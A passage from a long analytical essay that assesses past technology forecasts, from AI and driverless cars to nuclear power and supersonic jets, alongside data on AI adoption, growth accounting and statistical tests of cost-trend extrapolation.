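The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation required intuition, which computers could not have. No single date marks when machine translation succeeded, because it improved gradually over decades, though it became much more fluent when Google adopted neural networks in 2016. Shannon made a better forecast in 1963, when he wrote that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning and "may take some time".

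The table lists famous mistakes, so it leaves out the sceptics who were right. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and lost to a computer in 1989.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of his day would not lead to human-like intelligence. He was mocked when a chess program beat him two years later. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that "digital computers" could not do something when he meant computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s, which made his good argument about existing methods sound like a bad one about all possible machines.

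At their best, Levy and Dreyfus limited their claims to a particular period or method, while Bar-Hillel's remark about any imaginable program had no such limit. A time limit alone was not enough, though, as Kasparov's ten months show.

### Self-driving cars and radiologists

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, brought back confident forecasts around 2015, this time many of them about products. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected most of the company's rides to be in autonomous cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020.

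The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions by executives about driverless cars. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), 18 had fallen due and all were too optimistic, as none had come true, even late. Brooks chose the predictions to illustrate hype, and he counts a car as driverless only if no remote human helps it, so his chart cannot show how often forecasts of this kind fail.

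Driverless taxis did arrive, but on a smaller scale than forecast. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. Waymo operated in five American metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Its main early rival, Cruise, closed in December 2024 after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Tesla's service in Austin began in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each.

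Waymo's cars still depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked intersections. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. The executives' forecasts were a few years too early about what the cars could do in selected places, and much further off about how many people would use them.

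Radiology shows a similar gap between what AI can do and its effect on jobs. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, most of them for narrow tasks such as spotting a stroke. Yet radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, according to the magazine *Works in Progress*. The *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

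The ten-year period in Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast ended in November 2026. His capability forecast is hard to score, because "do better than radiologists" could mean reading one kind of scan or every kind. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong under either interpretation. A student who followed it in 2016 would have missed a decade of strong demand. Demand stayed strong partly because radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, and partly because cheaper and faster scans can lead doctors to order more of them.

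### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has left the fullest record of any forecaster who expected slow deployment. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and he has graded them every year since. He runs a company that makes warehouse robots and has criticised rivals' claims for years, so he is not a neutral judge. The table lists some of his predictions and their status in his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), published in August.

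| Prediction | Date given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks has already marked it right |
| A driverless taxi service between any two points in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Too slow by about eight years, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
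| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Brooks says right, with large language models in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context in general use | 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Right, but the share was under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Brooks has already marked it right |

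Brooks's clearest miss is his prediction that a driverless taxi service would not arrive before 2032. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this" but refuses to count it because people intervene remotely. He has decided to accept services with remote help for his 50-city prediction, and by that standard the 2032 prediction failed.

He was also generous to himself about language models. They are a form of deep learning, so their success fits poorly with his prediction that something beyond deep learning would take over. He had expected popular articles declaring the deep learning era over by 2020, but the method instead grew far more powerful. He may have been too harsh on the conversational agent. He objects that language models cannot update their memory, but by 2025 OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, and another grader might accept that.

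Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 considered him very pessimistic. The wording of his predictions limits what his record can show. A "not before" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early, so it counts as right even if the event never happens. For example, his electric car prediction counts as right even though electric cars' market share was far below 30%. His predictions that something would happen *by* a date were riskier, and some were too optimistic, such as weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026.

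The latest edition also settles seven predictions before their dates have passed. Its judgment on 50 cities looks safe, because Waymo would have to grow from about ten cities to 50 in 2027. Its judgment on care robots rests on weaker evidence, the lack of visible progress since 2018. Coulom also knew the state of the art in Go, and his ten-year estimate was proved wrong in less than two years.

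## Technologies that were expected to transform society and did not

Electricity and computers both succeeded, so judging from their histories alone risks survivorship bias, which can reverse the apparent direction of forecasters' errors.

Suppose commentators predict that each of 100 new technologies will reach annual sales of $50 billion. Ten become general-purpose technologies, of which seven reach $1 trillion and three reach $40 billion. The other 90 sell nothing. A historian who studies only the ten general-purpose technologies would find that 70% of the forecasts were too low, even though 93% of all 100 forecasts were too high.

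Yet the commentators also expected too little from the 100 technologies taken together. They forecast total sales of $5,000 billion, and the actual total is:

7 × 1,000 + 3 × 40 = $7,120 billion

New technology as a whole can therefore bring large benefits even if the rate of failure is high. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Combatting Tech Hype* (2020), use similar reasoning to defend risky investments, suggesting that an economy that stopped making them might lose more than it now loses to hype. The 93% matters more, though, for someone judging a single technology.

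### Attempts to count the failures

*MIT Technology Review* has published lists of ten "breakthrough technologies" since 2001, choosing them for their potential to change people's lives. Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, put the total at 240 and name several failures, including phones with 3D interfaces (listed in 2010) and nanomaterials that would instantly heal open wounds (2007), but don't give a success rate. The magazine has reassessed its first list, but Duarte and Zhang complain that it drew no lessons for later ones.

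The economist Jeffrey Funk judges such lists by sales and profits. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019), he says that forecasts in *Technology Review* and *Scientific American* have failed to come true, or have presented essentially the same technology each year under a new name. Sales are easier to check than changes in people's lives, but they miss benefits people get for free and depend on when they are counted. Funk doubted the high hopes for Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger pods through near-vacuum tubes, and for electric cars. He was right about Hyperloop. Brooks notes that all the companies formed to commercialise it have shut down. But electric cars went from under 3% of new cars sold worldwide in 2019 to more than 20% in 2024.

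The verdict on natural language processing, which was on the magazine's 2001 list, also depends on when it is made. Duarte and Zhang class it among technologies that may not have succeeded much on their own but became a foundation for others. An auditor in 2010 could reasonably have called it a disappointment, but large language models have since made it one of the list's best choices.

A low success rate on these lists is also only weak evidence of overprediction. The magazine's editors chose technologies for their potential and gave no probabilities, and Duarte and Zhang want them to keep making bold choices that may well fail.

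The other main source is the research firm Gartner, which has published its "hype cycle" since 1995. The cycle is a curve of expectations that rises to a peak, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs as people find practical uses. Each year Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve. Gartner says innovations often take three to five years to move through it, but that "some fall off along the way".

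Three studies have checked how well technologies follow the curve:

- **Mullany.** The investor Michael Mullany (2016), in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, traced more than 200 technologies through the yearly lists. Over 50 appeared only once, and just a handful travelled from one end of the curve to the other. But Gartner could also drop a technology because it had matured, or list it again under another name.
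- **Dedehayir and Steinert.** Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. They tested whether expectations rise, fall and recover as the model says, so their results don't give a failure rate for the technologies.
- **The Economist.** The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover.

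The Economist's "fifth" is easy to misread as a success rate. If 20% of technologies complete the cycle, and 40% of those that enter the trough recover, then about half of all technologies enter it:

0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

About 30% of the total therefore fell into the trough and stayed there. The other half includes technologies that spread without a bust, as cloud computing did, and others that never got far enough to have one. The Economist doesn't say how many were in each group, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Some technologies in the trough may still recover.

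All three studies depend on Gartner's judgement of how excited people were. The lists are also a poor sample of technologies that might transform society, because they include technologies such as corporate blogging, which few people expected to change the economy's growth rate. According to Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005), that year's 44 entries included corporate blogging and podcasting alongside carbon nanotubes and speech recognition.

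Mullany, quoted by the technology writer David Gerard, suggests that survivorship bias makes the hype cycle seem more reliable than it is. The usual examples are railways and the internet, which both recovered from investment crashes. A forecaster who looks only at them will expect every crash to end in recovery.

### Nuclear power

American forecasts of nuclear power are unusually easy to score because officials gave both a number and a year. The magazine Resources reported in the late 1960s that utilities were ordering reactors so fast that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated them, kept raising its projections. The table compares official forecasts of generating capacity, in gigawatts (GW), with the outcome. The figures for 1974 and 1975 come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, and the 1979 figure comes from the GAO, which audits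 the government for Congress.

| Forecast | Target year | Forecast capacity | Actual capacity | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1967 | 1980 | About 150 GW | About 52 GW | 2.9 |
| AEC, 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 GW | About 98 GW | 8.4–15.3 |
| AEC, 1974, low figure | 2000 | 850 GW | About 98 GW | 8.7 |
| AEC's successor, 1975, low figure | 2000 | 625 GW | About 98 GW | 6.4 |
| Government expectations before the Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 2000 | 340 GW | About 98 GW | 3.5 |

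Slower growth in electricity use was enough to make the 1972 forecast wrong. American power stations had a total capacity of about 810 GW in 2000, so the AEC's lower figure would have been too high even if reactors had replaced every other kind of plant. Forecasters had seen decades of rapid growth. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* reports that the country's generating capacity rose from 102 GW in 1955 to 480 GW in 1975, or about 8% a year. Growth in demand slowed from the mid-1970s, and utilities needed fewer large plants of any kind.

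Cost was another obstacle. In *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the government's energy statistics agency, Gielecki and Hewlett explain that manufacturers sold several early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs. Utilities could at first count on state regulators to let them recover construction costs through higher electricity prices. When they could no longer count on this, a reactor that took many years to build became a much riskier investment.

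Regulation and waste disposal added to nuclear power's difficulties. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, stricter safety rules forced owners to take reactors out of service to modify them. The US government planned to open a permanent store for nuclear waste in 1998, postponed the opening to 2003 and then to 2010, and has still not opened one.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 can't have started the decline of nuclear power in the United States, because utilities never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. They then placed no more orders for decades. The GAO did not foresee how many existing projects utilities would cancel. In one of its 1979 scenarios, the government immediately stopped issuing construction permits, but utilities finished the plants that already had them. Capacity in that scenario still reached 152 GW,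 about 50% more than the country actually got.

Adoption of nuclear power reached a plateau in the United States, although reactors kept improving after orders stopped. Gielecki and Hewlett report that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 7.4 per reactor in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. Average output rose from 57% of the maximum possible in 1987 to almost 71% in 1992. Nuclear power provided 21% of the country's electricity in 1993, so it had not failed as a product. Physics was not the obstacle to wider use, since France was getting about three quarters of its electricity from reactors by 2000.

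That plateau was hard to see in usage figures. The number of working American reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991 because utilities were still finishing plants they had ordered by 1973. Forecasters could have seen the change more than a decade earlier by looking at new orders.

### Nanotechnology and supersonic airliners

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. Funk compares this with the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most heavily promoted nanomaterials. He puts that market at far less than $5 billion in 2019, which would make the forecast more than 200 times too high.

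The two figures measure different things, however. A forecast for nanotechnology as a whole can include the full price of any product that contains a nanoscale part, and computer chips alone bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The consultancy Lux Research used such a broad definition and counted more than $1 trillion in sales of "nano-enabled" products in 2013. By that standard the forecast came true early, but mostly because sales from existing industries were counted as nanotechnology. Funk's narrower comparison is a better guide to whether new materials changed the economy, though it leaves out some real uses of nanotechnology in medicine and electronics.

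Carbon nanotubes fell short of expectations mainly because of cost and competition. They are exceptionally strong and can conduct electricity well, but manufacturers struggled to make long, uniform ones cheaply. Meanwhile, silicon chips and carbon fibre were improving, which raised the standard nanotubes had to beat.

Supersonic airliners also worked but found few buyers. By 1967 airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, the jet that Britain and France were developing. Only 14 entered airline service, and the last one retired in 2003. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned far more fuel per seat than larger, slower jets, which became a serious handicap when oil prices rose in 1973. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land that year because of the noise, which closed off many of the most valuable routes.

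Nuclear fusion faced a more basic obstacle, which was getting the technology to work. Funk calculated in 2019 that the US government had spent more than $30 billion on fusion research, yet no fusion reactor had generated any electricity.

### Whether AI belongs with these failures

Funk and *The Economist* placed AI among technologies that might disappoint. In 2019, Funk pointed to losses at AI companies, including about $580 million at DeepMind in 2017. In *Blinded by the Hype*, Vinsel and Funk later grouped AI with NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and advised readers to judge both by the market rather than the news.

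In August 2024, two months after Gartner had placed generative AI past the peak of the hype cycle, The Economist advised readers to expect "easy come, easy go", as 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) describes. The Economist noted that AI had gone through decades of booms and busts without reaching the final stage of the cycle, and cited a Census Bureau survey in which only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year.

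The dip in adoption did not last. About a quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the survey's question has become broader since 2024. Customers paid OpenAI alone more than $10 billion in 2025. Hyperloop, fusion power and instant wound healing had no comparable customers when people were most excited about them. Most technologies on a list of heralded failures are therefore poor comparisons for AI today, though they were reasonable ones for AI in 2001.

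Sales don't prove lasting demand, though. Companies can sell a product below cost for years, as Funk says of ride-hailing firms, and customers may cut back when the price rises. Widespread use makes complete commercial failure unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a stall.

The failures that remain relevant are technologies that stalled after people adopted them at scale. American nuclear power is the clearest example. Another is handheld electronic organisers such as the Palm Pilot, which were common among office workers in 2001. Wallbank recalls in *De-hyping the hype cycle* that Gartner then expected them to reach mainstream maturity within three to five years, but the whole category collapsed. Airliners are a third example, because their cruising speed has barely changed since the first successful jets of the late 1950s, even though passenger numbers have grown more than tenfold since 1970.

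These three cases would count differently in a forecast about AI. Reactors stopped spreading while they were still improving, and airliners stopped getting faster while their use grew. Organisers disappeared, but smartphones took over their functions and spread much further. A forecaster who predicted the decline of organisers would have been right, but badly wrong to conclude that people would stop carrying small computers. Similarly, a stall in large language models would be a plateau for AI only if no other method took over.

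Nobody has compiled a full list of technologies that stalled after wide adoption, so there is no base rate for them. Such a list would be hard to compile because most successful technologies stop spreading once nearly everyone who wants them has them. A useful count would have to separate these technologies from cases like nuclear power, where adoption stopped far below what informed people expected.

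## How fast earlier general-purpose technologies spread and how much growth they added

Economists have measured how quickly successful technologies spread and how much they added to growth. These measurements give base rates for outcomes, regardless of what anyone had forecast. They cover only technologies that spread, so they describe what to expect from AI if it resembles electricity or computing more than it resembles nuclear power.

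### Adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This average lag fell by about four years for each decade later that a technology was invented. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the sample to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones. It found an average lag of 41 years in 139 countries and also found that lags had declined.

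These lags run from a technology's invention to a country's first use of it, which can be long before most people there have it. They are averages over rich and poor countries, so they are a poor guide to the United States, where people often use a technology early. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people then use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on arrival but falling further behind on intensity. Adoption can therefore plateau in many countries even after a technology has reached all of them.

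For AI, the length of the lag depends almost entirely on which year is chosen as the date of invention. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. The lag is about five years if counted from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and 66 years if counted from 1956, when AI became a research field.

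Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a predictable height, when the data include how much people use each technology. Forecasters often assume that adoption follows this curve, but fitting it to AI use is therefore an unsafe way to predict when use will level off.

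### Generative AI compared with early computers and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports from nationally representative American surveys that 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used AI that generates text, images or code by late 2024. In an earlier round, in August 2024, the share was nearly 40% (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure.

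The researchers counted from each technology's first mass-market product. They used 1981, when IBM released its personal computer; 1995, when the internet opened fully to commercial traffic; and 2022 for generative AI. Other dates are defensible. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, makes personal computers look slower and AI's lead larger. Software developers could use GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and by that date generative AI took more than four years to reach 45%. Its lead over the internet would then mostly disappear, since about half of American adults were online in 2000, five years after the internet's start date.

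The definition of use matters at least as much. In the late 2024 survey, 27% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC launched, so AI is slightly ahead on weekly use and far behind on daily use. Both comparisons are rough because the 1984 question did not cover how often people used a computer, and it included terminals connected to large shared machines.

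The low cost of trying AI also makes early use less informative. A personal computer in the early 1980s cost several thousand dollars in today's money, so most buyers had a serious purpose for it. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of Americans surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI, but only about 16% used it every day.

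### How much growth each technology added

Growth accounting divides economic growth among its sources. In its simplest form, the contribution of one technology to growth in output per hour is:

contribution = *a* × *k* + *b* × *p*

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to owners of the technology's equipment, and *k* is the annual growth of that equipment per hour worked. The second term covers the industry that makes the equipment, where *b* is the industry's output divided by GDP and *p* is its annual productivity growth. Suppose income from computers is 5% of national income, computing equipment per hour worked grows by 10% a year, computer makers' output equals 2% of GDP, and their productivity grows by 15% a year. Computing then adds 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 percentage points a year.

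Under this formula, a technology that improves quickly still adds little to growth if *a* and *b* are small. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) says steam raised British growth so late partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts made the standard historical comparison. The table's steam figures come from his *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), and its rounded electricity figures come from his *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). For computing, Crafts used estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, but the table uses their later update with David Byrne.

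| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | about 0.4 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929 | about 1.0 |
| Information technology, US | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
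| Information technology, US | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| Information technology, US | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked about a century after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. Computing added more to growth than steam ever had, even in the years when Solow saw no sign of it in the productivity statistics. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers so soon.

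The electricity figure for the 1920s is the least certain. Most of it is gains in factories that used electric motors, and the simple formula leaves those gains out. The estimate of them depends on David's finding that growth in motor capacity was associated with about half of the surge in manufacturing productivity. Half of 5% a year, in a sector that made up roughly a quarter of the economy, is about 0.6 percentage points a year. If the association was partly coincidence, electricity contributed less.

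Even at their peaks, these technologies added between 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. To produce the 15% growth in Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI would have to add about 13 points, almost nine times what computing added in its best decade.

### How rarely growth itself changes

A technology can add to growth while total growth slows. Computing added 0.77 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1995, but productivity grew at only about half its earlier rate because other sources of growth had weakened.

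American output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1870, apart from depressions, wars and recoveries. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without changing the rate much for long. One plausible explanation is that each new technology's contribution to growth made up for the fading contribution of older ones.

An effect plateau is therefore less disappointing than it sounds. Growth of 2% a year multiplies income by about 19 over 150 years, and much of that increase came from the technologies on economists' lists. One should usually expect growth close to its old trend from a general-purpose technology, even one that changes daily life completely.

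Temporary changes in productivity growth, such as the American booms of the 1920s and the late 1990s, are common. The slowdown of the 1970s is the strongest candidate for a lasting change.

The Industrial Revolution is the clear case of a lasting increase in growth. British output per person grew by well under 0.5% a year in the late eighteenth century and by about 1% a year in the middle of the nineteenth, and growth never returned to its old level. The further rise to about 2%, as the United States became the leading economy, could count as another. One or two lasting increases in about 250 years are too few for a precise base rate.

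Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the most important feature of the Industrial Revolution was "the ‘invention of a new method of invention’", which sped up technological progress in the long run. Productivity did not grow rapidly in the short run. Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution as the model for AI therefore has to expect a similar delay or explain why AI would be faster.

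### AI use in late 2026

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that had rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, which immediately raised the measured share. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. There is no sign of a plateau in those eleven months.

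Most American businesses are small, so the share of firms using AI understates how many people work at firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that they accounted for 32% of employment. A chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, averaged over six surveys.

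Firms have forecast their own AI adoption fairly well over six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% said they planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June matched this, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% expected to be using it six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The October figure was slightly higher.

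The share of American employees who use AI at work daily grew by about 60% in the year to August 2026, while the share who use it at least a few times a year grew by less than a fifth. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% used it daily in August 2026 and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives 10% and 45% for a year earlier. However, the Stanford lab cites a survey that found a fall in use at work.

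AI has so far changed how people work only modestly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reported that frequent AI users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked.

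Effects on firms have been harder to find. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people. Nearly nine in ten worked at organisations that regularly used AI, but only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations were now using AI at scale. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant.

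The same survey is a small test of job forecasts. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but about half that share reported a reduction a year later. In the Census Bureau's supplement of late 2025 and early 2026, which Tabarrok describes, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

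### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November. The bureau raised the figure to 2.4% in December, as Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reported. The revised figure is one percentage point above the average for 2006–2022, but AI may not be the cause of the difference.

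There are two reasons not to credit AI with the latest productivity growth. That growth is barely higher than the average for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put that average at 2.2% a year. Output also includes data-centre construction and other AI investment, which adds to GDP before anyone uses the equipment.

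Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Take an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, in which annual spending on AI rises from $300 billion to $500 billion. If half of the increase goes on imported chips, which do not count towards domestic output, the direct effect on growth is:

100 / 30,000 ≈ 0.33 percentage points

If spending stays at $500 billion the next year, it adds nothing further to growth, and if it falls back to $300 billion, it subtracts about as much as the earlier increase added. This happens whether or not the data centres prove useful. An investment boom can therefore make AI's economic effect look dramatic while the use of AI still adds little, and the end of the boom can make the effect seem to level off while the gains from use are growing.

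The gains from use must be estimated separately, and estimates disagree. In an earlier version of their survey paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming reported that workers using generative AI saved time equal to 1.4% of all work hours. If workers had spent all of that time on equally productive work, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4%, or roughly 0.7 percentage points a year over the two years after ChatGPT's release. But workers may overestimate how much time they save, and they may spend some of it on breaks.

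Executives report much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5 percentage points a year. That is close to what steam added at its peak and what electricity added before 1919, so even a gain that the executives probably considered ordinary would put AI among the major technologies of the past.

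### Automated research and bottlenecks

All of these growth rates come from economies in which people did the inventing. The best reason to doubt that the old rates will apply to AI is that AI may be able to do the inventing instead. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually, but argues that AI could be a revolutionary exception if it eventually replaces human labour. The IMF article also describes AI as likely to be a new method of invention, the feature Crafts thought essential to the Industrial Revolution.

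Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate, because new ideas are getting harder to find. The supply of trained people limits how long that can continue. A single increase in research effort would raise growth only temporarily, so a lasting rise requires effort to keep growing faster than before. If AI could do all of the research, effort could grow as fast as firms could build computers, and the resulting economic growth would pay for more computers. This feedback could keep research effort growing at the faster rate.

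The usual reply is that the slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in a research project instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then runs faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

If automated work takes no time, automating 80% of a project makes it five times faster, and automating 95% makes it 20 times faster. A drug company could design a medicine in an afternoon and still need years to find out whether patients live longer. The same applies to the whole economy. When automated work gets cheaper, its share of spending can shrink, as farming's did, and growth then depends on whatever remains slow. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in 2017 that bottlenecks could hold growth down even with extensive automation.

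This reply is a convincing argument for delay but a much weaker one for growth staying near its past rates. If machines took over half of all work at negligible cost, and the people who used to do it moved to the other half, output would double. Spread over 20 years, a doubling would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, more than twice computing's best contribution. Bottlenecks would keep AI's contribution within the historical range only if the work AI could take over were a fairly small part of the economy, or if the change took many decades.

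The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much work will continue to need people, and how long it will take to reorganise the rest. Current growth figures can't settle either question. Steam, for example, added almost nothing to British growth in the eighteenth century, and an economist who had measured this correctly in 1800 would have had little reason to expect its larger contribution after 1830.

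## Statistical tests of trend extrapolation and sudden jumps

Records of economic growth contain very few changes of trend, but yearly cost records exist for dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer. Researchers use these cost records to test trend extrapolation by hindcasting. They take the data up to some past year, apply a fixed rule to forecast later years, and compare the forecasts with the actual costs.

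### Two rules for falling costs

One rule is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. The other is the experience curve, or Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In symbols:

exponential trend: cost = starting cost × e^(−*rt*)

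experience curve: cost = starting cost × (total made by now / total made at the start)^(−*w*)

Here *t* is time in years, *r* is the rate of decline and *w* is how strongly cost responds to cumulative production. If *w* is 0.45, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 27%. If that doubling takes three years, cost falls by about 10% a year, since 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and the two rules give the same forecast. If production slows because adoption plateaus, Moore's law implies that cost will keep falling at the old rate, while Wright's law implies that it will fall more slowly.

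Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies and found that total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. They tested six forecasting rules and found that Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

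Nagy and colleagues scored the size of the errors but not their direction, so the scores can't show whether the rules predicted too much progress or too little. The errors grew quickly as the forecasts looked further ahead. From data ending in 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

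Using both rules does little to reduce error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Applying an experience curve also requires deciding whose production counts. For electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, *The structure of technological learning* found that different defensible choices gave materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

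### Why errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average change + noise

Using logarithms turns a constant percentage change into a constant amount. The noise represents unpredictable events, such as a shortage of raw material, which have permanent effects in this model. If a shortage raises the price by 15%, the next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price does not tend to return to the old trend line.

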